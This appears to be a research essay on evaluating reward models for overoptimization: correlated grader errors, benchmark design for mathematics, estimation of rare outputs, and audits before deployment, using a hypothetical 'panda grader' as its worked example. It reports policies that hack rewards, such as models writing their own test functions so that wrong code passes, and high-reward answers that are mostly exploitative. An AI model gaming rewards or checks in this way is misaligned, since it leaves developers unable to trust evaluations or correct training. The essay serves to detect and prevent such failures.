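The models give the same scores whether the answer really is better by $h$ or they all overrate it by $h$. If five graders share a bias and all score a paragraph 3 points too high, their scores are the same as if the paragraph were really 3 points better. Only outside information about quality, or an extra assumption, can distinguish the two cases.

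Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part $c$ and an independent part $u_j$ with the same variance for all $J$ models. The variance of the average error is $\mathrm{Var}(c) + \mathrm{Var}(u)/J$, while the expected disagreement is $\frac{J-1}{J}\mathrm{Var}(u)$, which doesn't involve $c$. With five models and $\mathrm{Var}(u) = 1$, the expected disagreement is 0.8 whether or not the models share errors, but the variance of the average error is 0.2 if they share none and 1.2 if the shared part has variance 1.

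Afrin and Shihab show that when errors are normally distributed, best-of-n overstates the winner's quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log n}$ on average, where $v$ is the variance of the models' average error. For best-of-1000, this limit is 1.7 points if the models share no errors and 4.1 if they do. Adding more models could lower the 4.1 only to 3.7.

The same problem appears in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on the combined judgments of several language models, in the hope that their weaknesses would differ. The reward curve was smoother than with a single judge, and accuracy on school-level mathematics improved at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the combined reward kept rising, so the policy had apparently found answers that the judges jointly overrated. Eisenstein and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about ensembles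 of reward models.

A stronger judge can supply the missing outside information, but its own errors distort the result. Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise in such a judge looks exactly like an error shared by all the models under test. Using two judges whose errors are independent of each other solves this problem. Testers measure the models' errors against each judge separately, then calculate the covariance between the two sets of measurements, which cancels out the judges' noise. Independence is most plausible for judges that work in different ways, such as a program that checks the answer and a held-out language model.

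## How should a test set be built when an optimizer will use the reward model?

A fixed test set requires far fewer resources than an attacker policy, and developers can reuse it for each new reward model. Kim and colleagues compared 16 ways of building one to find out which kind of test best predicts how a reward model will perform under optimization. They used mathematics, where people can agree on which answers are right.

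### Sixteen designs for the same problems

They first needed a measure of how badly optimization goes. They ran best-of-n with 14 public reward models, using up to 1,024 answers to each of 500 high-school problems. Let $x$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. At each $x$, $g(x)$ is the true quality of the answers that the reward model picks, and $f(x)$ is the true quality of the answers that a gold standard picks. Both curves start at zero and have the parabolic form that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n. The degree of overoptimization is the area between the curves, divided by the area under the gold standard's curve:

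$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx},$$

where $k$ is the largest distance reached, here about 2.4.

For example, let $f(x) = x(0.8 - 0.1x)$ and $g(x) = x(0.6 - 0.2x)$. The areas are 1.84 and 0.81, so $\gamma$ is 0.56, meaning the reward model misses 56% of the gain the gold standard would have achieved over that range. The name is slightly misleading, because the measure counts every shortfall, not only declines. A reward model that picks answers at random has a $\gamma$ of 1 even though it never makes the answers worse.

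Measuring $\gamma$ took more than 500,000 scored answers per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a small test whose results would track it. Each of their designs pairs right and wrong answers to the same 500 problems. The table gives results for six designs with MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, a policy specialized in mathematics. A reward model passes a problem only if it scores every right answer above every wrong one. The last column is $r^2$, the share of the variation in $\gamma$ among reward models that their test scores explain. Here, $\gamma$ is measured with correctness as the gold standard.

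| Right answers | Wrong answers | $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from a GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three restyled versions of one GPT-4o answer | 0.21 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three, from varied models | 0.92 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from varied models | 0.94 |
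| Three, from varied models | Three, from varied models | 0.94 |

The first row is the design that RewardBench uses for mathematics, and scores on it barely predict how well a reward model picks the best of 64 answers. The design pairs right answers written by people with wrong answers written by machines. People skip steps, so their solutions averaged 219 tokens, compared with 407 for the machine-written ones, and a reward model can pass by preferring short answers. OpenAssistant's 1.4-billion-parameter reward model scored 95% on this design, but only 20% once GPT-4o had rewritten the right answers. When choosing from 64 answers, it picked a correct one for just 26% of the problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B picked a correct answer for 53%, although it scored only 66% on the RewardBench design.

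Restyling adds little because the three versions repeat the same mistake, while answers from different models contain different mistakes. When a single model supplied all the wrong answers, $r^2$ ranged from 0.50 to 0.75 depending on the model. When the models were chosen at random, drawing new wrong answers hardly changed the result.

All the wrong answers in these tests are random failures, yet the best designs predicted the results of selection up to 5.9 nats. So random failures can be informative if they come from many sources and resemble the right answers in length and style. However, the 14 reward models ranged from excellent to nearly useless, and differences that large are easier to predict than the difference between two good models. With so few reward models, the 95% interval for an $r^2$ of 0.94 is roughly 0.82 to 0.98, which is too wide to rank the best designs.

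Kim and colleagues warn against choosing the design that tracks $\gamma$ most closely. One design with an $r^2$ close to 0.9 for $\gamma$ had an $r^2$ of only 0.74 for the performance of policies trained with PPO, while another design reached 0.83 for PPO performance. They suggest that PPO depends more on stable scores than on a strictly correct order, and they recommend using $\gamma$ to check a benchmark rather than as the goal of its design. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. They had PPO results for only nine or ten reward models per policy. The trained policies' accuracies spanned just 4.2 percentage points, and chance alone can move an accuracy measured on 500 problems by about 2 points.

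*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) had already introduced RewardMATH, which pairs one right answer with nine wrong ones from various models, to replace RewardBench's mathematics problems. According to *AceMath* (2024), most reward models' accuracies fell from above 95% on RewardBench to around 30% or lower on RewardMATH. Part of that drop is due to the format, since guessing scores 50% on RewardBench and 10% on RewardMATH. Better evidence for RewardMATH is that reward models that did well on it tended to lose less true quality in best-of-n, while RewardBench scores showed no consistent relation to that loss.

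### Failures too rare to sample

A test set of a few thousand answers gives little information about a failure that a policy produces once in 100,000 attempts. Researchers have developed ways to estimate such small probabilities without waiting for the event to happen.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares methods for estimating the probability of outputs that occur between once in 100,000 and once in a billion runs. Each method was allowed 65,536 runs of a small language model, and its estimates were checked against about 4.3 billion random runs. The most accurate method was importance sampling, which searches for inputs that trigger the output and reweights the results, as Uesato and colleagues did for the falling humanoid. Another method splits the model's internal state on each input into two uncorrelated parts and recombines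 parts from different inputs. This turns 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones, so the method can estimate an output's probability even when no search has found an input that triggers it.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that searches for the rarest outputs often find none and so give an estimate of zero, while recombination tends to overestimate. Their own method uses a series of thresholds. If one state in ten passes the first threshold, one in ten of those passes the next, and so on, six thresholds reach an event with a probability of one in a million. The best method depended on how heavily they penalized underestimates, and a safety tester may reasonably prefer an estimate that is too high.

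Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a test. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model responds with some harmful behaviour. They found that the highest probability $p$ to expect among $n$ queries roughly follows

$$-\log p = C\,n^{-c},$$

and they fit the constants $C$ and $c$ to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose the fitted value of $p$ is 0.0003 for 100 queries and 0.018 for 1,000. Then $-\log p$ has halved from 8 to 4. Halving it again gives a forecast of 0.14 for 10,000 queries, and once more gives 0.37 for 100,000. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries.

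*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a single query. The method alters the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weights those answers by how likely the original model was to write them. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

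All four papers estimate rare outputs of language models, not errors of reward models. Their methods could be useful for testing reward models because best-of-n multiplies a failure's probability by at most n. If a tester estimates that the initial policy writes a high-scoring wrong answer once in 100,000 attempts, best-of-1000 will return one at most 1% of the time. But Angell and colleagues knew which behaviour to make more common. A tester who doesn't know which answers a grader scores too highly can use the grader's score to guide the search, but still needs people to judge whether the high-scoring answers are bad. A forecast for the initial policy no longer holds once reinforcement learning changes the policy.

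*Whether or Where?* (2026) comes closest to filling this gap. It uses the calibration of a reward model's highest scores to warn of reward hacking in best-of-n sampling. The paper presents this as an audit to run before deployment, which requires independently verified answers.

### Working through the panda grader

The studies so far suggest a sequence of checks, although each has tested only part of it. Suppose the company wants to train its language model against the panda grader and has set aside 100 exam questions for testing. The table gives a possible budget, using Bukharin and colleagues' training figures of 32 GPU-hours for a reward model and 192 for a policy.

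| Step | Cost | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sample the initial policy and label each answer's class | Teachers read 500 answers | Yes, on robots |
| Compare the classes' mean scores | Almost nothing | Yes, on robots |
| Examine best-of-n winners up to n = 1,024 | 102,400 answers to generate and score | Yes, on language models |
| Run five short trainings | 96 GPU-hours, at a tenth of full length | Partly, on coding tasks without a learned reward |
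| Label the winners without using the grader | Teachers read up to 1,100 answers | Partly |
| Hold out each of five failure families in turn | 160 GPU-hours | Only with edited answers |

The company first draws five answers to each question from the language model. If it can collect more, it should probably add answers per question before adding questions, because Wen and colleagues found that this made better use of a fixed budget. Teachers who can't see the grader's scores then sort the 500 answers into classes.

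| Class | Answers | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 150 | 0.80 |
| Restates the question | 50 | 0.66 |
| Fluent but wrong | 100 | 0.40 |
| Other wrong answers | 200 | 0.20 |

By the tilt formula, gentle optimization makes a class more common if its mean is above the overall mean of 0.47. The company should therefore expect more answers that only restate the question, even though the grader scores correct answers highest. Robot experiments by Luo and colleagues support this kind of prediction. The company can also reuse the labelled answers to calculate the harm-aware accuracy that Shang and colleagues propose.

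If no class of wrong answers had scored above the mean, the company could expect the common failures to become rarer at first. But it would have learned little about failures too rare to show up in a sample of 500, or about a few very high scores in a class with a low mean.

Next, the company draws 1,024 answers to each question and takes the highest-scoring one among the first 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024. Teachers read only these winners, at most 600 answers. Suppose the winners are correct for 30, 48, 63, 70, 61 and 47 of the 100 questions. The grader's score would not have revealed the decline after 64 answers. The difference between 63 and 70 could be chance, but the drop from 70 to 47 is too large to be chance. The 53 wrong winners at 1,024 answers also show teachers what the grader overrates.

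The amount of optimization in such a test matters. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) ran best-of-n on school-level mathematics with up to 512 candidates, and the accuracy of the ordinary method fell severely. If all 100 winners at n = 1,024 were correct, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of similar questions produce a wrong winner. But PPO can move much further from the initial policy than best-of-1024 does.

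### Short trainings and several seeds

Frick and colleagues call a full training run the gold-standard test of a reward model, but say it is prohibitively expensive. Short runs are cheaper, and the best evidence on what they can predict comes from coding. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained language models on programming problems whose automatic checks had loopholes. In one version, the model could get a wrong program passed by writing its own test function. *SimHack* defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploited a loophole.

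The initial hacking rate did not determine the onset. Some policies that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach the halfway point, and the same initial policy reached it at very different times when Deng and colleagues changed the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of answers per problem. Drawing more answers per problem could make the onset earlier, probably because the policy had more chances to discover the loophole. The company can therefore use its comparison of class means to predict that a failure will grow, but not when it will dominate. If the company draws fewer answers per question in its trial runs to save money, it may delay the failure it is looking for.

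Repeated runs with identical settings varied too. When Deng and colleagues used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of five others, the average error was 23.5%. They then built a simulator that tracks how often the policy gives correct, hacking and other answers to each problem. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and predicted the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new training recipes. The simulator's average error was 11.3%, lower than the error from using five real runs of each recipe. It also helped them choose problem orders that delayed the onset by 96.6% on average.

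Collecting that evidence took 325 runs and about 9,000 GPU-hours. The rewards came from programs, and nobody has shown that the method works for a learned reward model, whose errors are usually harder to detect than a rewritten test function.

For the panda grader, five seeds are much better than one. If a failure appears in 30% of runs, a single run misses it 70% of the time, and all five miss it 17% of the time. No number of short runs can rule out a failure that begins after they end, like the late collapse in *ScalePRM*.

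### Who decides which winners are good?

Best-of-n and the short trainings both produce answers that the grader scores highly, so its score can't show which of them deserve a high score. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) counted genuine and exploitative answers among those with rewards above 0.85. It found 32 genuine and 74 exploitative answers in a test of sycophancy, 10 and 109 in a test of length bias, and 2 and 303 in a test of code gaming. More than 99% of the high-reward answers in the code gaming test were therefore exploitative.

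*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, recommends auditing the policy's logged trajectories separately from the reward and the accuracy score. In its example, a search agent kept searching without basing its answers on what it found. The reward went up, but the behaviour was directly visible in the logs. Developers can also go back to the logs of old runs when they have new questions.

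The company should have teachers audit the exam grader, preferably teachers who didn't label its training data. If the original teachers tended to reward confident writing, the grader has probably learned to do the same, and those teachers would approve its mistakes. A second language model is a cheaper auditor, but it can share the grader's errors. When Kim and colleagues extended their test designs to safety, they used a language model to judge the selected answers, and the $r^2$ was no longer significant, which they attribute to the judge's instability.

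Even careful labels contain mistakes, and these matter more when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 answers are bad, and a teacher catches all 100 but also wrongly marks 2% of the good ones as bad. The teacher flags 298 answers, of which 198 are fine. A second teacher can check all 298 with fairly little work. Finding any bad answers the first teacher had missed would take far more work, because someone would have to reread a sample of the other 9,702. Mathematics labels contain mistakes too. The RewardMATH project cites findings that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K, the dataset underlying RewardBench's mathematics problems, are incorrect.

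### Holding out families of failure

Suppose the company now repairs the grader with examples of bad answers. They fall into five families: restated questions, keyword lists, padding, facts about the wrong animal, and promises to answer later. If the company trains the grader on some restated questions and tests it on others, the grader may pass by recognizing that one pattern. The company can instead train on four families and test on the fifth. Testing every family this way requires training five reward models.

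A pass is evidence that the repair taught the grader something more general than a list of known tricks. Wu and colleagues saw this kind of generalization after training on paraphrases, but nobody had optimized the test edits against their new model. A grader that passes all five tests could still fail on a sixth family that nobody has thought of, much as KataGo kept losing to new attackers. The company should therefore repeat the best-of-n test and the short trainings on the repaired grader.

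### When results expire

The results apply only to one grader, one initial policy and one training recipe. If the company switches to a newer language model, some failures will become more common and others will disappear. The teachers then have to label new answers, unless the company can put an upper limit on how many times more often the new model writes any given answer than the old one.

The policy also drifts during training. In the adversarial auditing experiments, exploitative answers grew to 26%, 40% and 42% of the policy's output in the three tests. Huang and colleagues show a policy exploiting a reward model that had accidentally learned to favour apologies. They also found that a policy's internal states looked clearly different when it wrote overoptimized answers. A monitor could use that difference to signal when teachers should label a new batch, but this is only a proposal.

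A test set also loses value once it influences the reward model. Wu and colleagues suspect that recent gains on standard benchmarks are partly due to overfitting. This can happen even if nobody trains on the test answers. Suppose a company tries 20 versions of a reward model that would each order 80% of all possible pairs correctly, and tests them on the same 500 pairs. If their errors are unrelated, the best version will score about 83% by luck, and the company will report an improvement even though that version is no better than the others.

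The company can limit this by dividing its questions into three parts before it begins. It uses the first to repair the grader, the second to choose between versions, and the third only to test the final candidate. Each part needs its own questions and, ideally, its own kinds of failure. If the grader fails on the third part and the company repairs it in response, those questions have become training material, and teachers have to mark a new set before the next decision.
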